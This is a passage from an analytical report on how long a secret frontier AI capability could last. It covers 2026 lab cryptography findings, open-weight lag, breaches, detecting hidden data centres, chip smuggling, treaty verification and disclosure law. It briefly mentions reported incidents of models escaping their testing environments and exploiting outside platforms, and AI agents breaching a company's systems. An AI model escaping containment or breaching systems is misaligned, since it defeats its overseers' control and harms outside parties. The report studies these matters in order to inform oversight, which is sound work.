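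These discoveries are separate from the four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30, two days before the warning. Lattice cryptography is the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards meant to replace today's encryption. The papers described a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer, and they did not break the standards. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them in full. The secret discoveries concern algorithms that people already rely on, and Whitehouse said that they and the published results were "not in the same ballpark".

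### Why reveal it at all?

GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography secret for decades because not knowing about it put nobody in danger. But a weakness in existing encryption leaves banks, hospitals and the government itself exposed until they replace the affected systems, and they won't hurry unless somebody gives them a reason. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so each month the weakness stays secret could expose more messages.

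The agencies decided to reveal that the weaknesses exist but not what they are, much as Harold Brown did with stealth in 1980. The disclosure had immediate effects. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight companies that backed a faster transition the same day, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value.

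The disclosure also revealed to every capable rival that there was something to find. Truman's 1945 announcement did the same for the atomic bomb, but looking for a mathematical weakness doesn't require uranium or a factory. In their statement, the companies conceded that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, the pause protects the secret from theft but doesn't stop rivals from discovering it themselves.

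The government may try to keep the next discovery secret for longer. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a requirement that the agency see any significant findings first. The proposals might never become binding, and Reuters could not establish how the NSA would enforce them. They would bring part of a private industry close to the need-to-know system of a classified program. Altman has said the government should decide "who sees what when" in this case.

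VandeHei reports that the NSA examines AI companies' unreleased models and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The public did not know about these reviews until he described them.

### How soon do rivals catch up?

Outsiders usually can't see when a company's internal model or a rival's first gains a capability, so they can't directly measure how long the company was the only one to have it. Instead, they measure how long after a public model's release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, reaches the same benchmark scores.

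That lag has shrunk. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-4, about 16 months after GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

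None of these figures includes the time a model spends inside the company before release. The full lead over open-weight models is the sum of the two:

| Model | Months inside before release | Months from release to an open-weight equivalent | Total lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| First reasoning model | At least 10 | 4 | At least 14 |
| A model held for six weeks in late 2026, general ability | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
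| The same model, cybersecurity | 1.5 | 6–7 | 7.5–8.5 |

The last two rows are illustrations that use Mythos Preview's six weeks. A company that kept a model to itself for a year would add a year to its lead, unless a rival reached the same point in the meantime.

The three-month figure could be too short for a capability that stays secret. Developers can train a new model on the answers of a released one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Outside companies could not collect answers this way from a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. An average score can also hide a large gap in one subject, as the longer lag in cybersecurity shows. No standard benchmark measures the ability to discover new weaknesses in encryption.

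The figure could also be too long, because open-weight developers are not the only competitors. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done it too by the end of the month, a little over two months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos. OpenAI's model must have existed for some time before the test, so the true gap was smaller. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which a comparison of public models would miss.

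The cryptographic discoveries are the most striking case of rivals finding things at about the same time. GCHQ and its allies had the concept of public-key cryptography to themselves for six and a half years, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in widely used encryption within the same few months. It isn't clear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, the company that found them first had them to itself for months at most. If they found different ones, each may still be the only company that knows its own, though both have shown that they can make this kind of discovery.

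### What thieves and intruders have taken

Companies have disclosed several security incidents since the start of 2025. None of those below is known to have exposed a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy.

| Date | Company | What outsiders obtained | What the company says they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI, through a supplier called Mixpanel | Names, email addresses and rough locations of some business customers | Chats, passwords, payment details |
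| March 2026 | Anthropic | Unpublished files, including the draft announcement of Mythos | Weights, customer data |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | About 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, its programming tool | Weights, customer data |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a contractor | Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview | Access to Anthropic's own systems |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, through third-party software | Some customers' contact and account details | Weights, source code, conversations |

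Anthropic caused both March incidents by mistake. In the April incident, first reported by Bloomberg, a small group in a private online forum gained access to a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They could give it instructions but not copy it.

The October intruder was a security startup called Cathedral. Cathedral said its AI agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk. The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

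Insiders have also taken technical files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. In 2022 and 2023 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files on the chips and software used in Google's AI data centers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

The companies' assurances about weights are less comforting for a secret like the one in cryptography. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, so copying them takes time and may set off alarms, whereas a mathematical weakness might fit in a few pages or be overheard by a hidden microphone. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal exactly this work, and the internal messages that Cathedral says it reached are an obvious place to look for it.

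The public list of incidents is probably incomplete. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024.

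## Could the chips and data centers of a secret AI project be hidden?

A government could probably hide a data center holding a few thousand AI chips, but hiding one with 100,000 would be difficult. None of the AI secrets in the previous section came out because somebody noticed a data center. The companies had reason to hide what their models could do, but not the data centers themselves. Hiding the site matters when a government or company has to conceal that it is running a large project at all, for instance because a treaty forbids it.

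### What a large project looks like from outside

Chips and data centers are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The rest is people, code and data. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts. If cooling and other overheads add 30 percent, the total is 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, about half as much as is given off by a reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten bombs a year.

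The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognize data centers in satellite images. The main halls are usually the largest buildings on the site and have flat, often pale roofs. Clustered cooling towers have round fan openings several feet across, and backup generators stand in evenly spaced rows. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These are rough guides because designs vary. In hot countries, for example, the electrical substation may be indoors.

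Photographs taken months apart also show how fast a site is growing. The same study compared company announcements with photographs of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found enough inconsistencies to advise against relying on the announcements alone. But photographs of a data center's roof don't show how many chips are inside or what they are being used for.

Specialists are another possible clue. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing, as Flerov noticed with physicists in 1942. This clue is likely to weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a government can copy an AI researcher without recruiting anyone.

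### How small can a site be before it disappears?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each detection method works as a site shrinks. It measures a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
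| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

Satellites are good at finding data centers that use about 10 megawatts or more. A hall for 10,000 chips covers only about 2,000 square meters, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have even one cooling tower, so a building with many of them stands out. In one test, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones. Infrared sensors can help show that a building gives off heat, but many industrial buildings do. An installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

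Electricity records are a useful second check because a data center, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night. A local utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, though the customer could also be a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. At a tenth of a megawatt, it could be a supermarket. The check also requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can block.

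The other technical methods are more limited. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Most of the data traffic in a training run stays inside the building, where outsiders can't intercept it. Vibration sensors can help confirm that an underground site is active, but only if somebody already knows where to put them.

That makes human sources especially important for small sites, although a small site also has fewer people who might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement and gives more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. Governments could start using these methods with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Scher suggests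 paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its program offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

All these thresholds assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Against a determined state, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help, which suggests it considers their current methods inadequate.

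A site at the edge of detection, with 10,000 H100 chips, could repeat GPT-4's training in roughly two months. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure given in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. The same article describes a hypothetical American national project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, then runs 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The site with 10,000 chips would need about 950 years to match that run. A small hidden site could therefore reproduce a model from 2022 but could not compete with the largest open projects on computing power alone. Better algorithms narrow the difference every year by reducing the computing power needed for a given result.

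A secret project could try to avoid detection by spreading its computing over many small sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the communication needed between distant data centers about a hundredfold. Clark points out that such methods break an assumption behind much AI policy, that watching the largest data centers is enough. But more sites also mean more chances to be caught. If each of 100 sites independently had a 2 percent chance of being discovered in a year, investigators would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that year, and the first might lead them to the rest.

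### Following the chips from the factory

Investigators can also trace chips from the factory. This works unusually well for AI because few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information shows which companies own 15.7 million of them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of these, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

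The limit is generous in one way, since a single owner would have to collect every untraced chip in the world to reach it. A million chips would also have to be spread out to stay hidden. In one place, they would draw about a gigawatt, as much as Meta's planned Hyperion data center, which the company expects to cover an area almost the size of Manhattan.

The limit could also be too low. Knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is, and public research has matched only 15 percent of the 20.2 million to particular buildings, although it covered only large ones. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, and a count by owner might not show them as missing.

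Even the few companies at the center of the supply chain can lose track of their products. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* reports an American think tank's finding that Huawei used a front company to obtain more than two million AI processor dies from TSMC, enough for a million of Huawei's AI chips. US rules bar Huawei from buying such chips. The breach surfaced when a TSMC die was found inside a Huawei processor, according to MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*. By then the dies had been made and delivered.

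A buyer's own records sometimes reveal its chip purchases. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that China's military published over three years, and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. A project that had to stay secret would presumably not publish such documents.

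### How many chips have been smuggled to China?

Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can go missing in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

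Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 chips. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Supermicro and Megaspeed's missing processors. If investigators had overlooked those two cases, the public record would show about 30,000 chips. Most of the allegations are untested in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

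Epoch's researchers combined two estimates. The first starts with chips leaving legal channels. They discounted each allegation for doubt, then scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. For the share caught, they used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on that guess. If 150,000 of the documented chips reached China, the total would be about 190,000 if investigators caught 80 percent of the traffic, 600,000 if they caught 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they caught 10 percent.

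The second estimate starts with the sellers inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of them, so Epoch's researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who imported chips directly. The median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are only partly independent because some of the same chips and news reports appear in both.

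The think tank CNAS (2025) reached a similar figure. It estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Epoch's median for that year is 169,000, but its method for counting sellers comes from CNAS, so the agreement is weak confirmation. No reliable total exists to check these estimates against. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries to answer it by counting both the chips China could have bought and those its AI models need.

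If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has left no public trace. But smugglers were hiding the chips from American customs officials and sold them to many ordinary buyers, including an electrical appliance company, so it doesn't follow that China has a secret data center with 360,000 chips. A government project would have to collect them again, and might find it easier to divert chips that China bought legally or made itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that new American rules could let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, a more powerful chip than the H100, and warns that auditing them inside China will be hard.

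### How much could China hide before a treaty?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both countries would move their AI chips into data centers that the other side could inspect, so the plan depends on how many chips either country could keep out of those data centers.

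A supplement to the plan estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The median is roughly 0.5 percent, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the authors. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and runs the operation well, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It also counts a diversion as successful if American officials suspect it but lack unambiguous evidence.

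In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about a million. Epoch estimates that China had already smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the world's computing power, by the end of 2025. That is consistent with the range because the world total is growing fast. The same chips would be only a third of a percent of the 2029 total, even if they all still worked and China diverted every one.

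*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write parts of the plan, gives the reasoning behind such a low share. Most AI chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records can locate most of the others. The post says the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that it would take more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself using the remaining 1.5 percent.

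The Plan A team is less confident than these figures suggest. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and they have asked other researchers to improve the estimate. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent. That figure accounts for the possibility that neither country tries. The essay assumes that an American covert project could divert a similar share, but says the team studied that case less closely.

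The risk is so high partly because the plan would make AI research more open, including to covert projects. The essay estimates that with fully open research, 38 percent of all progress in AI capabilities would leak to covert projects in usable form. Keeping the algorithms strictly secret would reduce that to 7 percent, but outside experts could not then check whether the permitted AI systems were safe.

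The weakest part of the estimate is probably its assumption that American enforcement would be competent. Hundreds of thousands of chips appear to have reached China despite the existing export rules. A treaty would give inspectors much better access than customs officials have had, but the inspectors would start with those officials' records.

### Secret work in a building everyone knows about

Finding every data center would not reveal every secret AI project, because a company can train an ordinary chatbot in one hall and a model it wants to hide in the next, and both halls look the same from above. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers and checking how known ones are used as separate problems. Anthropic and OpenAI did not need unexplained new buildings to find weaknesses in encryption in 2026.

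Much of the important work also needs little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. The user of a data center may also be in a different country. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around chip controls by renting computing power through the cloud. Satellite images of those data centers would show the buildings but not who was renting the computing power.

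Open data centers could be more dangerous than hidden ones. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that as companies and countries build up computing power for permitted uses, more of them could secretly redirect it to rapid AI self-improvement, and that one such project might reach superintelligence within a week. If so, inspectors who visited once a month could miss it entirely.

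Watching the buildings is still useful. A data center's size limits what its owner can do, and a project trying to build the most advanced AI eventually has to test its ideas at scale, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors can also install equipment at a known site. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and power sensors that could show whether a data center is doing more work than its owner declares. Many of these have yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips already under supervision, because inspectors who can't establish what a data center is doing can ultimately insist that it be turned off.

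These arguments mostly apply to different situations. Under a treaty with intrusive inspections, a known data center could be a risky place for forbidden work, and a cheater might prefer a small hidden one. Without such a treaty, no foreign government has the right to go inside, and a company's ordinary data center is an excellent place to keep a secret. Outsiders can see its construction and power use and estimate roughly how much computing it does, but they can learn almost nothing from them about what that computing has achieved.

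Countries may not use even a treaty right to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in any member country at short notice, and the country can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever invoked this right.

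## How long could a secret frontier AI capability last?

A company with close rivals could probably hide a frontier AI capability for several months, and a small government project with a large lead could probably hide one for two or three years. These estimates are rough because they rely on assumed yearly rates of leaks and theft by spies. Nobody has measured those rates for AI secrets, and the assumptions can be only partly checked against the historical record.

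### Three secrets in one capability

An AI developer may want to hide that a capability exists, how strong it is, or how to reproduce it. Earlier weapons programs had similar secrets of each kind.

| Secret | Historical parallel | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The atomic bomb project, hidden from the public for 3 years but never from Moscow | Claude Mythos Preview, 30 days after first internal use |
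| Strength | The KH-11 satellite's camera, hidden from Moscow for little more than a year | GPT-4's measured performance, 7 months |
| Method | Stealth, which no rival matched for about 32 years | GPT-4's size and training data, which OpenAI withheld at release |

The public usually learns that a secret AI capability exists before learning how strong it is, because a single sentence can reveal its existence, while its strength is harder to judge without using the model. For example, the public knew of OpenAI's first reasoning model for almost ten months before learning how well it worked.

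The method can stay secret longest, but keeping it secret protects an AI model less than it protected stealth aircraft. Russia and China examined the wreck of an F-117 and still needed about a decade to fly a stealth fighter. Someone who steals a model's weights can run a copy as soon as they have enough chips, without knowing how the developer trained it. They would need the method only to build the next model.

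### Why the secret might be short

Close competitors are the main threat to exclusive possession of a frontier AI capability. They use similar chips, read the same research and have tended to match each other's models within months.

AI companies also hire each other's staff. The Manhattan Project could bring most of the relevant experts under government control, but an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can leave. Dean Ball, a policy researcher interviewed by AI Frontiers, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Screening researchers would also be difficult. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, and a standard government background check can take months or years.

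A foreign intelligence service can also steal remotely. The largest cyber-espionage organizations have more than 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, said that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights.

Spies are likely to recruit insiders too. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, wants American intelligence officers to collect information on the performance and security of frontier models. He notes that many people who work on AI feel conflicted about it, and that some care more about its dangers than about which country wins. A foreign intelligence service could presumably appeal to the same concerns in an American researcher. Theodore Hall gave atomic secrets to Moscow for a similar reason. But Mulligan expects AI surveillance to make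 it riskier for spies to meet their sources, and AI tools to make false reports easier to invent. A rival might therefore receive many reports of secret models that don't exist.

Finally, companies need money, and a hidden product has no customers.

### Why it might last longer

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these pressures could weaken. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce much more capable successors. The author considers a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

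According to the essay, a company might keep a system secret because it fears that a rival state would steal the system, that competitors would speed up, or that its own government would shut it down or take it over. It would also have less reason to sell its best model if the model were more valuable doing research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) similarly predicts that companies will increasingly use their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire working lives.

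The essay's most original argument is that a few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't go home or talk to a reporter, and whose every action the company can record. The company could move junior staff to other projects to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. If the risk of a leak is proportional to the number of people who know, as in Grimes's model, cutting the group from 1,000 to 50 would reduce that risk by 95 percent.

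An AI workforce could also expose the secret without any employee talking, for example if a model broke into another company's computers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Funding is a harder problem. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, but it had a famous product. A secretive company could raise money by continuing to sell weaker models, or by giving a few firms in a lucrative field such as quantitative finance limited access to a better one.

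The essay also argues that outsiders would have little to notice. The company would have built most of its data centers beforehand, and the buildings don't reveal what they are used for. An employee who announced that the explosion had begun might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do.

Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- One doubted that progress would jump suddenly enough to surprise people, and thought that cheap models a step behind would do much of the same work.
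- The same reader thought the evidence so far counted against secrecy, since companies had mostly built in public.
- Another said that a whistleblower could be believed by producing a model's outputs, research logs or a large volume of internal correspondence. The author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers as a result.
- A third warned that a company could spread false leaks in advance, so that people would ignore a real one.

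Later events support part of the essay. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models of 2026 internal, but did not keep them secret. The historical cases also support the essay's point about evidence, since vague warnings rarely ended a program's secrecy.

### A deterrence plan that needs rivals to see

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which hiding a major AI project from a rival power would be difficult and dangerous. It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead in AI, because that lead would be a threat whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear balance of the Cold War.

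The sabotage would start with espionage and could escalate to covert tampering with training, open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centers. Each step requires knowing which project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think finding this out would be easy for now, because one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

They don't want governments to rely on spying alone, because a country that suspects a secret project but can't find it might attack a data center that only runs chatbots. They suggest that rivals use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, possibly carried out by AI systems that report on compliance without revealing code. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military deployments.

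The two accounts conflict only if they concern the same audience. A rival could know about an AI project for years while the public did not, as happened with the U-2. But the threat of sabotage would not restrain a project that rivals had not noticed. A rival might also see a site without learning its purpose, as American intelligence did at first with the Syrian reactor.

### Could the law force a company to tell?

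In December 2026, no American or European law generally required a company to tell the public about a model that only its own staff used. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and Europe and found that "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release in most of them.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a company to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and doesn't count access given mainly for development or testing. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the reporting rules as current from January 1, 2026.

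The law still requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks, normally every three months. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs these summaries to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Only officials who need the information may see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

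Under this arrangement, a small new audience learns about some secret capabilities, but the public does not. Important capabilities might also go unreported. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of weapon, crime or loss of control. A model that excelled only at mathematics might not meet that definition. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

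SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents when they report dangers, including those from unreleased models. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. These protections do not cover disclosures to newspapers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

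AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having enacted similar laws on transparency and incident reporting.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, even if training hasn't finished. But the duties apply only to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether that exemption would cover a model used secretly to design a company's next product. The EU's whistleblower protections now cover people who report breaches of the Act, but keeping a model secret doesn't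 breach the Act if the Act doesn't apply to that model.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | In force | Mostly exempt |
| California's November recommendations | Not law | Independent testing during training and development |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government testing before internal use |
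| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Unclear, since approval is tied to release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Unclear |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A company could develop and use a new capability well before then. Even under this bill, the first outsiders to learn of a secret model would be government employees, who might have to keep it secret too.

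Congress could also weaken the existing duties. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would override state AI laws. None of the three federal proposals in the table would override stronger state laws.

These laws would do little to expose a government project. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

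### Adding up the risks

A secret can come out through any of several causes, and the first to occur ends it. If the causes are independent, their yearly rates can be added. The total can exceed 1 without making exposure certain. At a total rate of 1.2 per year, for example, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 percent.

Exposure here means that either a rival or the public learns that the capability exists. All the rates below are assumptions.

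| Yearly rate | Company with close rivals | Small state project with a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and accidents | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Espionage | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Use or disclosure | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Total exposure rate | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Median time until exposure | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| Independent rediscovery | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Theft of the capability | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total rate of losing exclusivity | 1.7 | 0.45 |
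| Median exclusive possession | 5 months | 1.5 years |

Each median is 0.69 divided by the corresponding total. For the company, 0.69/1.2 is 0.58 years, or about seven months. Espionage informs a rival but not the public, so without it the company's median time until the public knows is nine months. The state project could stay hidden from the public for a median of 4.6 years.

There is a 54 percent chance that a rival develops the same capability before any outsider learns that the company has it (1.4 / (1.4 + 1.2)). This happened with public-key cryptography, which outside researchers reinvented before learning that it had already been developed in secret.

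Seven months could still matter a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. At that speed, seven months would bring almost six years of progress.

### How well does the evidence support these rates?

The company's rediscovery rate has the best support. A rate of 1.4 per year implies a median wait of six months before rediscovery, close to the measured lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity. Their three-month lag in general ability would imply a rate of 2.8 per year.

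The company's exposure rate is low compared with recent cases. AI capabilities have become known about one to five months after they first existed, which corresponds to rates between 1.7 and 8.3 per year. Most of the companies involved were preparing a release or did not want to stay silent for long, so a company determined to hide a capability should keep it secret for longer. The size of that difference and the split between leaks and disclosure are both guesses.

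The rates for espionage and theft are the least certain. In the historical cases, the first outsider learned of a program after a median of five years, which implies an annual rate of 0.14 for all causes. The company's rate of 0.3 for espionage alone is based on the assumption that hacking has made spying much easier. The rate for theft of the capability may need to be lower. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each been developing frontier models for at least four years, and none of their disclosed security incidents is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights. If the theft rate were 0.3 at each company, the chance of 12 company-years without a theft would be only 3 percent, so either the rate is too high or thefts have gone unnoticed or unreported. A thief might also need only a few pages of ideas, which are easier to take than weights.

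For the state project, the assumed rate of public exposure is 0.15 per year, close to the 0.12 implied by the historical median of six years. The assumed rediscovery rate of 0.3 is somewhat higher than the historical cases suggest. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, which implies a rate of 0.17, and academics took about three and a half years to match GCHQ's working method, which implies 0.2. A higher rate seems reasonable because AI research moves quickly and a rival doesn't have to find uranium.

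The large lead is the most doubtful part of the state scenario. American agencies learned about the encryption weaknesses of 2026 from private companies. This suggests the government was not far ahead in that field, though it could have been hiding what it already knew.

### What would change the answer?

| Scenario | Median time until exposure | Median exclusive possession |
|---|---|---|
| Company, all rates halved | 14 months | 10 months |
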